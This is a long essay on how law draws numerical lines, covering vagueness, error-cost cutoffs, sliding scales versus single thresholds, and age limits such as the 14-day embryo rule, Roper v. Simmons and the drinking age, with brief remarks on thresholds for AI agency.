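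Her explanation covers most of the usual reasons for fixing a point. Somebody has to decide each case, as the judge in Endicott's example has to convict or acquit each of the million rave organizers, so a legislature that doesn't draw a line leaves the job to someone else. If it draws the line in advance, a researcher knows on day 10 what the law will allow on day 15. Two laboratories with embryos of the same age get the same treatment, even if one has a friendlier inspector, and inspectors have less discretion to abuse. Warnock's remaining reason was political. She thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope. People can gradually stretch a limit like "early development" without announcing it, but extending a 14-day limit to 15 days requires changing the law.

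These are all reasons to have some limit, and they would support 5 days or 50 just as well. To decide roughly where the limit should be, lawmakers have to look at the consequences of setting it too low or too high.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Many cutoffs are meant to separate people who can do something safely from people who can't. A simple calculation shows roughly where such a cutoff belongs. Suppose officials can see only where each person stands on some scale, such as hours of practice. Let *p* be the share of people at a given point who are competent, *a* the harm from wrongly admitting an incompetent person, and *b* the harm from wrongly excluding a competent one.

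If officials admit everyone at that point, their mistakes are the incompetent people, and the average cost per person is (1 − *p*)*a*. If they exclude everyone, their mistakes are the competent people, and the average cost is *pb*. Admitting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*

Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *b*), and so

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, officials should admit people when more than 75 percent of them are competent. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so 30 and 10 would give the same answer. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

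An invented example shows what this implies for the choice of a number. A town issues permits to drive forklifts, and it has 10,000 applicants spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours of practice. The share who can drive safely rises by one percentage point with each hour, so that 40 percent are safe at 40 hours and 90 percent at 90. A permit for an unsafe driver costs 3 units in accidents, and a refusal to a safe driver costs 1 unit in lost work. The best cutoff is then 75 hours. It still leads to plenty of mistakes, because the town turns away about 2,810 safe drivers and gives permits to about 310 unsafe ones, at a total cost of 3,750. Other cutoffs compare as follows:

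| Cutoff (hours of practice) | Total cost of mistakes | Increase over the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 65 | 3,950 | 5% |
| 70 | 3,800 | 1% |
| 75 | 3,750 | none |
| 80 | 3,800 | 1% |
| 85 | 3,950 | 5% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 33% |

A cutoff five hours too high or too low adds about 1 percent to the loss, while one 25 hours off adds a third. In this example the extra loss is 2*d*², where *d* is the distance from the best cutoff in hours, so doubling the distance quadruples the extra loss. Small errors add little because refusing and admitting an applicant near the best cutoff lead to almost the same loss. At 76 hours, the average loss is 0.76 from refusing an applicant and 0.72 from admitting one.

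The skeptic's sorites argument requires competence to rise gradually, and when it does, choosing one cutoff over a neighboring one makes very little difference. The exact cutoff would matter a good deal if the share of safe drivers jumped from 20 to 95 percent at a particular hour, because each applicant the town refused just after the jump would add 0.80 to the total instead of 0.04. But in that case the town could use the jump as a natural boundary.

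Disagreement about how bad each error is widens the range of reasonable cutoffs. Someone who thinks an unsafe driver is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal gets a cutoff of about 67 hours, and someone who thinks it is four times as bad gets 80. A town council whose members hold these views could settle on 70, 75 or 80, partly because round numbers are easy to remember. None of the members could defend 20 hours, which would do more than twice as much harm as 75 even at the middle estimate. This reasoning is roughly a numerical version of Holmes's test.

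Real lawmakers seldom know *p* this well, and *a* and *b* are partly moral judgments. The exact position of a line can also matter more than the forklift example suggests. Warnock reported that scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days of embryo research could teach them a surprising amount. If so, the benefits of research may rise steeply just after day 14.

### The person just below the line

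A safe driver with 74 hours of practice gets no permit and may fairly complain that another hour would have taught her nothing. The cutoff is nearly the best one for the town, but that is no comfort to her. Of every 100 applicants with 74 hours, 74 are safe, and refusing them causes a total loss of 74 units. Admitting all 100 would have caused a loss of 78 units, through accidents caused by the other 26. The two totals are nearly equal, but she still bears her own loss in full so that strangers can avoid accidents she would not have caused.

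If the town lowered the cutoff to 74 hours, someone with 73 would have the same complaint, so her complaint can't support any particular alternative. An examiner who judged each driver separately would also fail a driver barely worse than one who passed, and neither would have known beforehand whether they would pass.

The refusal is easier to defend because she could find out about the 75-hour cutoff before she started, and she can do another hour next week. A cutoff that shut her out for life would need a much better justification. The size of the loss matters too. The legal scholar Adam Kolber criticizes laws under which a tiny difference in the facts greatly changes the consequences.

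### Seamless facts

Some philosophers think the unfairness would remain wherever the line was placed. In *Vagueness in Law* (2016), Diana Raffman argues that when a court has to separate two nearly identical cases, the trouble comes from applying a law that requires sharp decisions to a world without sharp breaks, not from vague words. Loudness, for example, rises smoothly, and better wording in a statute wouldn't change that. Judges can't rely on the permissible stopping places that ordinary speakers use.

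*Metaphysical Vagueness, Identity of Legal Cases, and the Rule of Law* (Trávníček, 2024) applies this to the million raves. Convicting every organizer would be absurd, but a judge who convicts one and acquits the next can't cite a relevant difference between them. On Raffman's view, such a decision threatens the rule of law, which requires judges to decide cases on their facts.

Trávníček tries to stop the argument with a proof by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Suppose it is indeterminate whether case X is identical to case Y. Then X has the property of being indeterminately identical to Y. But Y doesn't have that property, because Y is definitely identical to itself. Things with different properties are different things, so X and Y are distinct. Trávníček concludes that neighboring cases are always distinguishable in principle, and that a judge can't excuse an arbitrary verdict by saying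 that the facts themselves are vague.

This reply doesn't seem to address the problem. The judge needs a difference between two neighboring raves that matters to the residents' distress, and Evans's proof doesn't supply one. Nobody thought the two were the same rave, and a good enough sound meter could tell them apart.

It's better to accept Raffman's point about the facts and look at who draws the line. If the legislature bans amplified music above 60 decibels at night, a judge who convicts at 61 decibels and acquits at 59 can cite the statute. The limit of 60 is still arbitrary, but legislators set it openly and in advance, without knowing which organizers would exceed it, and the judge can't adjust it to suit a particular defendant.

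Precise numbers don't remove every hard case. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) opens with an Ontario regulation that forbade people in and around Ottawa to take a bullfrog unless its tibia (shinbone) was at least five centimeters long. The drafters may have hoped to avoid arguments about what counts as a "large" bullfrog. But a frog might have one tibia longer than five centimeters and one shorter, or a curved tibia that measures four centimeters against a ruler and six with a tape.

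In *Vagueness and Legal Theory* (1997), Endicott says that even a blood-alcohol limit could have borderline cases. He also says that courts can avoid the sorites problem by replacing a vague standard with a precise one, for example by announcing how many days count as "within a reasonable time". But lawmakers should not always make the law more precise. Banning police from ever using force would be much more precise than banning inappropriate force, but police sometimes need to use force, so the law has to keep the vaguer wording.

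Endicott argues that nobody can remove vagueness from law entirely, so judges will sometimes face cases that the law doesn't settle, and they can't always treat like cases alike. He thinks this is compatible with the rule of law because judges also have an independent duty to resolve disputes, and they respect the rule of law when they carry it out. Silk adds that if vagueness does threaten the rule of law, it does so whichever theory of vagueness is correct. A numerical cutoff can't remove the threat, but it leaves judges with far fewer unsettled cases; with a cutoff for tibia length, the Ontario courts would have to deal with an occasional curved tibia instead of every middle-sized frog.

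### Lines that slide

A line that is reasonable today may not last. Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, separates two objections that people often confuse. The arbitrary result argument is an objection to the slope itself, because any stopping place would be arbitrary, while the horrible result argument is an objection to what lies at the bottom. His example of the second is the fear that lawmakers will allow embryo research for longer and longer periods until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. The forklift calculation may answer the first objection but not the second, which is a prediction about what people will do. Williams thinks the central question about such predictions is what a "natural progression" from one step to the next is supposed to be.

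Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), answers that there are many kinds. He counts as a slippery slope any situation in which a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that this person opposes. His main illustration is the worry that gun registration might lead to confiscation, which could happen in several ways:

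- People may come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants.
- They may ignore registration as a small change, and then ignore the next small change.
- A victory for supporters of gun control may give them political momentum.
- The paperwork may put some people off buying guns, which leaves fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation.
- The register would tell the government which houses to search, so confiscation would cost less.

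Volokh also discusses slippery slopes that start from a demand for equality. Cutoffs are especially prone to these because somebody is always just below the line. If the town gives the driver with 74 hours a permit out of sympathy, the driver with 73 has a stronger case than before.

The 14-day limit is only a partial test of Warnock's claim that a fixed number can hold. It lasted for decades, but for most of that time it had little practical effect. Warnock wrote that until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), the ethicist Anna Smajdor asks whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, since scientists began calling for an extension once it was feasible to pass it. The limit did eventually have some effect, as researchers destroyed an embryo at 13 days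 in 2016 to comply with it.

Warnock thought that the committee had perhaps been too cautious, but she opposed an extension at the time, for reasons that she openly said had "everything to do with politics". She feared that reopening the question would risk everything gained since 1990, and she wanted scientists to make full use of the days they already had.

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a new maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the regulator would enforce that limit as a license condition. The council hopes the research will improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Thirty days is later than any limit that Warnock's committee gave in days. In 1984 the closing of the neural tube was a reason to stop, but the council now gives it as something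 researchers could study if they continued.

Opponents of embryo research could call this the slippery slope they predicted, and on Volokh's broad definition they have a case. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who welcomes the proposal, says that Britain is fortunate to have a regulator that can oversee the longer experiments. Parliament created that regulator in the same law as the 14-day limit, so the earlier compromise has made the later step easier. But the council gave reasons for studying a particular stage of development, and it kept a fixed maximum. It didn't argue that one more day never makes a difference, which would justify 31 days as easily as 30.

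Volokh doesn't think the risk of a slide should always decide the matter. A country that sets up a police force takes a first step toward a police state, and some countries have become one, yet people accept the risk because they need police. He advises people to consider how much they like the first step, how much they dislike the last, and how likely the first is to lead to the last. Writing a number into law can make the slide slower and easier to see. Warnock predicted that changing her limit would take something as elaborate as her inquiry. The Nuffield Council's review involved an expert working group and a citizens' summit of 110 people, and its proposal still requires a change in the law.

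## Choosing between a single cutoff, tiers, a sliding scale and individual assessment

The forklift driver with 74 hours of practice gets nothing because the town offers only a full permit or a refusal. With tiers, the town could let people drive under supervision after 50 hours and alone after 80. With a sliding scale, it could give everyone a permit but charge an insurance fee that falls with each hour of practice. With individual assessment, it could ignore the hours and have an examiner test each applicant.

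### Dimmers and light switches

*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) treats a law as a relation between an input, such as how fast someone drove, and an output, such as a fine. The relation is smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy if a gradual change in the input sometimes does nothing and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. In Arkansas, for example, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten years on top of the usual sentence. Moving the sale from 100 feet to 900 makes no difference, but moving it from 1,000 feet to 1,001 rules out the extra ten years.

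People usually defend such laws by saying that the law has to draw a line somewhere. Kolber finds this inadequate, because a legislature could instead add one day in prison for every foot inside the zone. A sale right beside the school would then add nearly three years, and a sale at 999 feet would add a day. He thinks both main theories of punishment favor a sliding scale, because retributivists want punishment to match the seriousness of the offense, consequentialists generally want more punishment for more dangerous offenders, and seriousness and danger both increase gradually.

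The distinction between smooth and bumpy laws is separate from the one between rules and standards, though the two are easy to confuse. "No driving above sixty miles per hour" is a rule and "no driving at an unsafe speed" is a standard, but each determines only who has broken the law. Either could carry a flat fine of $100, which is bumpy, or a fine that grows with the speed or the danger, which is smooth. A legislature that replaces a vague test with a precise number therefore makes the line clearer, but the penalty still jumps by the same amount when someone crosses it.

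### Lines drawn in the dark

In many American states, killing someone recklessly is manslaughter, but it becomes murder if the recklessness is extreme. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) compares two drivers who each kill a pedestrian. One is just over the alcohol limit and fails to come to a complete stop. The other is at three times the limit and is speeding in the wrong direction. The first might be charged with manslaughter and the second with murder, but endless cases fall between them, and a jury has to decide which ones show "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

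Judges rarely tell jurors about comparable cases, and usually nobody tells them what sentence each verdict carries. Kolber compares their task to marking where the tall women begin in a line of a hundred arranged by height, without knowing whether "tall" means able to reach a shelf or able to play professional basketball. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. The traditional worry is that they might then acquit a guilty person to prevent a harsh sentence. Kolber replies that jurors without this information add noise to a very high-stakes decision.

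Kolber criticizes judges on similar grounds. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and the Supreme Court held that he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. The offense carried a minimum of thirty years, but the Court didn't consider the length of the sentence when it decided how broadly to read "used". Judges also rely on murder precedents from states with different sentences. Kolber likens this to comparing two families who "ground" their children, one for a day and the other for a month.

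A legislator can make the same mistake by choosing the number in a bill before deciding its legal consequences. In the forklift example, the best cutoff was 75 hours because a wrongful refusal did one unit of harm and a wrongful permit did three. If people without a permit could still drive under supervision, a wrongful refusal might do only half a unit of harm, and the best cutoff would rise to about 86 hours. Likewise, a limit of 200 unsupervised actions for an AI system could be far too low if exceeding it meant a ban, but sensible if it meant filling in a one-page form.

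### One faulty camera, three fines

Kolber also argues that smooth laws make small mistakes less costly. Suppose the speed limit is 60 miles per hour and a camera reads every car as going one mile per hour too fast. A hundred drivers pass it at each whole speed from 60 to 80. The error has these effects under three different fines:

| Fine | Drivers overcharged | Overcharge per driver | Total overcharge |
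|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for any speed above 60 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| $50 above 60, $100 above 70 | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| $10 for each mile per hour above 60 | 2,100 | $10 | $21,000 |

Under the flat fine, the hundred drivers who were obeying the limit at exactly 60 each pay $100 they don't owe. Under the sliding fine they each overpay by only $10, but so does every other driver, because every fine is one step too high. The sliding fine has the largest total overpayment only because it rises higher than the others, to $210 for a reading of 81. At $5 per mile per hour, the total overpayment would be $10,500, about the same as under the flat fine.

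So a sliding fine divides the error into amounts that few people would go to court over, without reducing the total much. But the camera then has to be accurate at every speed, not just around 60 as with a flat fine.

### What each design offers

A single cutoff also requires less precise measurement, which is an advantage in addition to the general reasons for fixing a point in advance. An officer who sees a car doing roughly 75 can impose a flat fine without knowing the exact speed. It is easier for a court to decide whether a drug sale took place inside a school zone than to measure the distance to the nearest foot.

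Tiers suit activities that people can learn in parts. Most American states license teenage drivers in stages. A learner may drive only with a supervising adult. An intermediate license lets the teenager drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, and a full license removes those limits. No single step is as large as going straight to unrestricted driving, each restriction addresses a particular danger, and teenagers get the practice they need for later stages. But every tier adds another line with somebody just below it. Police also have to know which license a driver holds to tell whether a midnight trip is legal.

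A sliding scale works best when the consequence can be adjusted in small amounts, as a fine can. German courts set "day fines", in which the number of days reflects the offense and the amount per day reflects the offender's income. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (Eisenberg, 2021) cites a report that German courts used these fines in about 79 percent of cases in 2010.

American accident law has moved in the same direction. Under the old doctrine of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly at fault could recover nothing. Most states now use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces damages in proportion to the injured person's fault. Someone with a $100,000 injury who was 10 percent at fault would once have received nothing and can now receive $90,000. Some states keep a cutoff within this scale and allow damages only when the other side bears more than half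 the fault.

Individual assessment tests a person's capacity directly instead of using a proxy such as age. In England and Wales, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they have enough understanding and maturity to make that particular decision. Lawyers call this *Gillick competence*, after a 1985 case about contraceptive advice for girls under 16. A 14-year-old who is competent to agree to a few stitches may not be competent to agree to major surgery.

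The drawback of individual assessment is that somebody has to assess each child for each decision, and emergencies leave little time for that. Two doctors may disagree about the same child, and a doctor who thinks a choice is foolish may be tempted to conclude that the patient doesn't understand it. *Skeleton Keys to Hospital Doors* (Cave and Cave) describes a hearing about a 17-year-old who had refused treatment for an overdose. The judge had very limited and conflicting evidence about her mental capacity, and he could avoid settling the question only because courts have a separate power to protect minors.

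Individual assessment is also as abrupt as an age cutoff, since the doctor must find the child either competent or not. It changes who gets which result, but not how much the results differ.

English medical law combines several designs. A statute makes a patient's consent at 16 or 17 as effective as an adult's, but until a patient turns 18, a court can overrule a refusal of life-saving treatment, even if the patient is competent. In one case, a judge accepted that a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness was competent to refuse blood products, but treated her views as relevant but not decisive. Cave and Cave recall a boy with leukemia whom a court required to have transfusions at 15, against his religious beliefs. He relapsed at 18, refused further transfusions and died. Cave and Cave would keep the line at 18 because it makes decisions predictable, but they want doctors and courts to examine more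 carefully whether very young adults are making their own decisions.

### In defense of jumps

Many legal decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether a hospital gives a transfusion or whether a police officer needs a warrant for an arrest. Kolber accepts that a single cutoff may be best for arrests. If only less serious crimes should require a warrant, and officers must be able to apply the rule easily, he finds it hard to think of a better line than the existing one between felonies and misdemeanors.

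Kolber also concedes that smooth laws have drawbacks. They often require more fact-finding, can give people less warning of the penalty they face, and may leave judges with more discretion, which can let in racial and other biases. A sliding scale also needs a starting point, because, he says, nobody wants the state to jail people for ten minutes for betraying a friend. But a slight error in placing that point matters less, because the penalties just above it are small. The main exception is when a small penalty costs more to impose than it is worth. A $10 fine may not cover the cost of its paperwork, so the scale may have to begin with a modest jump.

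Eisenberg also prefers smooth punishment but doubts that criminal law can achieve much of it. Money and time divide easily, but even a short stay in jail differs in kind from a sentence served at home. Rhode Island tries to connect the two by letting eligible offenders swap each day in prison for two days of home confinement with electronic monitoring. The other main obstacle she identifies is stigma. A felony record can bar people from jobs, housing and public benefits for years, and someone convicted of drug possession may face the same restrictions as someone convicted of a violent assault. Even if a judge fits the prison term closely to the crime, the consequences afterward can still jump sharply. A company could likewise pay a tiny, proportional fine and then have to declare a violation on every bid for a public contract.

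Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, have a more basic objection. A penalty can rise with the input only if cases can be ranked by it, and they think that courts generally can't rank the cases in the middle. They borrow an example from Endicott about the word "crowd":

- Group A is a thousand people scattered around Hyde Park.
- Group B is six people shouting in a tight knot outside a government building.
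- Group C is the same as B with one more person.

C is more of a crowd than B, but A seems neither more nor less of a crowd than either of them. A can't be equal to both, because then B and C would be equal to each other. This happens because "crowd" depends on both numbers and density, and nothing fixes how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

Katz and Sandroni find the same problem in attempts to measure inequality, using a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In a population of a thousand, one person is badly off and the rest are very well off. Then two are badly off, then three, until only one person is well off. Inequality could be getting worse, because more people have a complaint, or better, because being the only one badly off is especially humiliating. It could also get worse until the halfway point and then improve, or stay the same throughout because all these societies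 tolerate inequality. Katz and Sandroni think negligence, coercion and deception are no easier to put on a scale.

Comparative negligence fits this argument poorly. In *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, a review of an earlier book by Katz, Levmore points out that the law moved from an all-or-nothing doctrine to a continuous one even though several principles were involved. Juries now assign percentages of fault, although he concedes that the figures may be compromises among jurors. He suggests that another reason for all-or-nothing laws may be that they are more stable. If a price or penalty can move by small amounts, interest groups have a constant incentive to push it up or down.

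Katz and Sandroni's argument has little force against a sliding scale based on one measured quantity, such as speed or the number of actions an AI system takes between approvals. It is much stronger against a single score for agency as a whole. A yes-or-no law still faces some of this difficulty, since someone must decide whether group A is a crowd, but sorting cases into two categories takes less agreement than ranking them all.

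Katz offers a further defense of jumps. *Non-epistemic Uncertainty and the Problem of Legal Line-Drawing* argues that morality can require a jump without requiring it at any particular place. Its example comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people treat losses differently from gains. Treating them differently may be morally right even though nothing settles the baseline that separates a loss from a gain. If so, making the categories more gradual would remove a jump that ought to be there, but lawmakers would have no good reason for its exact location.

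### Which design fits

*Continuity in Morality and Law* argues that the reasons for and against gradual laws depend partly on local facts, and that we often lack the evidence to say how gradual a particular law should be. But some of those facts are fairly easy to find out, and they rule out many designs.

Tiers and sliding scales require a consequence that can be divided, such as a fine, a waiting period or the amount of required testing. A blood transfusion can't be divided, which leaves a choice between a cutoff and individual assessment. Some consequences that seem all or nothing can be divided on a closer look. Permission to drive, for example, can be limited to daytime.

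The choice depends partly on how accurately officials can measure the input. As with the speed camera, a sliding scale requires more accurate measurement than a single cutoff. If officials can distinguish only low, medium and high, three tiers use all the information they have, and a scale with a hundred steps would give false precision. If the measurement is only weakly related to what matters legally, no arrangement of cutoffs will help much, and individual assessment becomes more attractive.

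The number of cases largely determines whether a government can afford to assess them one by one. In the forklift example, the best cutoff still left 3,750 units of loss from mistakes among 10,000 applicants, so giving everyone a perfect driving test would be worthwhile only if each test cost less than 0.375 units. Testing only the 3,000 applicants with between 60 and 90 hours, and applying the 75-hour cutoff to the rest, would remove 1,800 units of loss, or 48 percent of the total. Each test would then prevent 0.6 units of loss on average, rather than 0.375, because mistakes are most common near the cutoff. Real examiners would make mistakes too, so the reduction would be smaller, but combining a cutoff with tests for applicants near it may still be better than using either alone.

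The choice also depends on who decides. A clerk can check a number, but judging maturity or danger takes training, and the people affected need some way to appeal. Where the affected party knows far more than the officials, the law can make that party supply the evidence. The European Union, for example, presumes that AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power pose special risks, but lets developers argue that theirs do not.

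## Age limits: using a birthday to stand for competence

Most age limits don't let a person argue that she is competent despite her age. A 17-year-old American can't vote for president, even if she can prove that she understands the issues better than her parents do. The age of majority, at which a person legally becomes an adult, is the closest human precedent for a cutoff on agency. Lawmakers want adults to be able to plan, weigh consequences and control themselves. These abilities grow gradually, but a clerk checks only a date of birth.

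### Twenty-one, eighteen and other ages

Until the early 1970s, Americans generally came of age at 21. During the Vietnam War the government could draft men at 18, but most states didn't let them vote until 21. In 1971 the Twenty-Sixth Amendment set the national voting age at 18, and all but two states lowered their age of majority around the same time. Cohen, Bonnie and colleagues report in *When Does a Juvenile Become an Adult?* that no state held a comprehensive inquiry into the effects on young people or the relevant developmental research. So 18 became the American age of adulthood largely through an argument about fairness to soldiers, and nobody chose it by measuring competence, though it may be a reasonable age anyway.

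The age of majority is only a default. People can make some medical decisions at 14 to 16 but cannot buy alcohol until 21. In *The Law of Emerging Adults*, Ryan adds that Americans under 21 need a co-signer to open a credit card and that young adults can stay on their parents' health insurance until 26. Ryan proposes a separate legal category for people between about 18 and 25, who would take on some responsibilities in stages, as new drivers do under graduated licensing.

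Different ages for different purposes make sense when the decisions call for different abilities or when mistakes do different amounts of harm. Most American states license drivers at about 16, before they can vote. The rule from the forklift example would seem to favor the reverse, because one reckless driver can kill a stranger and one foolish vote does almost no harm. But a teenager who can't drive may have no way to get to work. An examiner can also test driving by watching someone park a car, whereas a test of political judgment would be much easier to abuse, as Southern states showed when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

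Criminal responsibility has long started earlier than adulthood, since knowing that theft is wrong takes less maturity than managing a household. Under the old common law, courts could not punish a child under seven. The law presumed that a child between seven and fourteen was not responsible, but the prosecution could rebut this by proving that the child understood that the act was wrong. The presumption weakened as the child approached fourteen. Courts therefore used age alone for the clear cases and assessed the individual child in between.

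Modern American practice is less orderly. According to Cohen and colleagues, every state lets prosecutors try some juveniles as adults. A 2006 national report found that 23 states set no minimum age for this, and 14 was the most common minimum in the others. States widened these laws in the 1990s, when academics and politicians warned of a generation of young "superpredators" that never appeared. The slogan was "adult time for adult crime", which implies that the more serious the offense, the more mature the offender. Seriousness is a poor measure of maturity, because an impulsive 14-year-old's immaturity can be the reason they commit a terrible crime.

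### Reasoning matures before restraint

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Each participant spent two hours on computerized tests. Some tests measured the abilities used in calm reasoning by having participants repeat strings of digits in reverse order, hold items in working memory and produce as many words as they could in a minute. Others measured what psychologists call psychosocial maturity, which is mostly self-restraint. These covered how easily participants gave in to their friends, whether they would wait for a larger reward, how well they learned to avoid the losing decks in a gambling game, and how long they thought before making the first move in a puzzle.

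Scores for reasoning rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while scores for restraint rose steadily across the whole age range. Neither changed abruptly at 18, which is about two years after reasoning levels off and several years before restraint matures. Icenogle and colleagues therefore recommend one legal age, perhaps 16, for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another, 18 or older, for situations where those things are likely to impair a young person's judgment. Voting seems to belong in the first group and driving friends home at night in the second, so the proposal also suggests that the American voting age should be lower than the driving age, not higher.

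The study has limits as a basis for setting a specific age. It compared different people of different ages at one time, so part of the gap between 16-year-olds and 28-year-olds may come from when they grew up rather than how old they were. The relation between age and restraint also varied by country. Restraint leveled off in people's twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relation to age in Jordan or Kenya. Even in the full sample, the statistical model accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in restraint. Imperfect tests lower that figure, but age is evidently a poor guide to a particular person's self-control.

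An earlier study by Steinberg's group found the same plateau in reasoning at 16. Medical Xpress (2009) reported differences in maturity between 16- and 17-year-olds and people of 22 or older, and between 18- to 21-year-olds and people of 26 or older, but none between neighboring age groups, which is the pattern a sorites argument relies on.

Participants in the eleven-country study were under little pressure, since researchers tested them one at a time in homes and schools. Cohen and colleagues added pressure in their own experiment, which compared people aged 18 to 21 with groups aged 13 to 17 and 22 to 25. Participants saw pictures of faces and had to respond to some and hold back for others. *The Role of Affective Control in Emotion Regulation During Adolescence* classes this as a go/no-go task, a standard way to measure whether someone can stop an action they are primed to take. During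 the task, they expected a loud, unpleasant noise, a prize of up to $100, or nothing.

When a face looked fearful or the noise might come at any moment, the 18- to 21-year-olds controlled themselves about as badly as the teenagers, and worse than the older group. Scans also showed less adult-like activity in their prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control. The prospect of a prize affected mainly the teenagers. In calm conditions, the 18- to 21-year-olds did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. A 19-year-old may perform like an adult when calm and like an adolescent when frightened. Cohen and colleagues think this matters for setting age limits on criminal punishment and risky activities, and much less for voting or medical consent.

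The experiment can't show that self-control under threat matures at 22, because the researchers fixed the age groups in advance. The change could come at any point in those years, or gradually across them. Holding back a button press while waiting for a noise is also very different from walking away from a street fight.

Brain scans won't identify the age at which a person becomes mature. In Neuroscience News' *How To Define Maturity When the Brain Never Stops Changing*, the Harvard psychologist Leah Somerville says that researchers would first have to agree on what makes a brain mature, and that 18 "doesn't have any biological magic to it". Different brain regions develop on different schedules, and in one large study several were still changing at 30. In another, some 8-year-olds had more mature patterns of brain connections than some 25-year-olds.

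### A line at 18 for the death penalty

Christopher Simmons planned and committed a murder in Missouri when he was 17, and a jury sentenced him to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that juveniles are less blameworthy because they are more reckless, they give in more easily to outside pressure, and their characters are still forming.

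Kennedy admitted that 18 fits individuals badly. The qualities that distinguish juveniles from adults "do not disappear when an individual turns 18", he wrote, and some younger people are already more mature than some adults will ever be. He chose 18 because a line was necessary and society already draws one there for many purposes. The second reason rests on the age of majority, which the states had lowered without studying development. It still has some force, since it would be odd for a state to consider someone too immature to sign a lease but mature enough to deserve execution.

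Kennedy's strongest argument was against the alternative of letting juries assess each defendant's maturity, much as English doctors assess whether a child is Gillick competent. He feared that a brutal crime would overwhelm evidence of the defendant's youth. At Simmons's trial, the prosecutor had told the jury that being 17 made Simmons more frightening. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, replied that juveniles and adults differ only on average, and that a jury can recognize an unusually mature 17-year-old. She was right about the averages, since age tracks restraint only weakly. But a defendant whom a jury wrongly finds mature may be executed, while the state can still imprison a mature 17-year-old for decades if a fixed line wrongly protects him.

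Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his own dissent that the American Psychological Association had told the Court in *Roper* that people under 18 were too immature to deserve the death penalty, but had argued in an earlier case that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion. The two claims are compatible if reasoning matures before self-control. A pregnant teenager usually has days to think and can talk to a doctor. Steinberg told Medical Xpress that teenagers commit many crimes in groups, without planning, in heated moments when there is no time to consult anyone.

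But if poor self-control under threat is a reason to spare 17-year-olds the death penalty, it is also a reason to spare many 19-year-olds. Cohen and colleagues don't propose a new minimum age for the death penalty, but they think their findings support letting juvenile courts keep authority over young offenders until 21 or later, and reconsidering how courts sentence young adults.

### The twenty-first birthday

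After Prohibition ended in 1933, most American states set the drinking age at 21. Many lowered it after the voting age fell in 1971, reasoning by analogy with voting, and more people aged 18 to 20 died in alcohol-related crashes. Because of these deaths, many states raised the drinking age again, and in 1984 Congress pushed the rest to follow by threatening to withhold some of their highway funds. Cohen and colleagues cite a review in which crashes among underage youth fell by a median of 16 percent in states that raised the age.

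The drinking age of 21 lets researchers test the effect of a cutoff. Someone three weeks past her twenty-first birthday is hardly more mature than she was three weeks before it, but she can now buy alcohol legally. If the death rate changes gradually with age on both sides of the birthday but jumps at the birthday, legal access to alcohol is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that people drank on 21 percent more days once they turned 21, and that their death rate rose abruptly by 9 percent. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14 percent, suicides by 15 percent, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30 percent.

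Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011) summarizes a later article by the same economists. They estimated that a drinking age of 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 21. Deaths from internal causes, such as disease, barely jump at 21, which supports the estimate because a few weeks of legal drinking should have little effect on them. In *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime* (2015), Carpenter and Dobkin also found that Californians just over 21 were 5.9 percent more likely to be arrested than those just under 21.

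The method would mislead if something else important changed at 21. Canada provides a check because its drinking age is 18 in Alberta, Manitoba and Quebec and 19 elsewhere. *Impacts of drinking-age laws on mortality in Canada, 1980-2009* (2014) reports that deaths among young men jumped by 14.2 percent just after 18 in the three provinces with the lower age, and by 7.2 percent just after 19 elsewhere. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman (2016), in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control*, found a national jump of about 6 percent, almost entirely from road deaths, and knew of no other right that begins at the drinking age and could explain it. They think separate estimates for the two groups of provinces tell us little, because most Canadians live where the age is 19. The difference between 14 and 7 percent may therefore mean nothing. The timing of the jump is more informative, since it seems to follow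 the legal drinking age.

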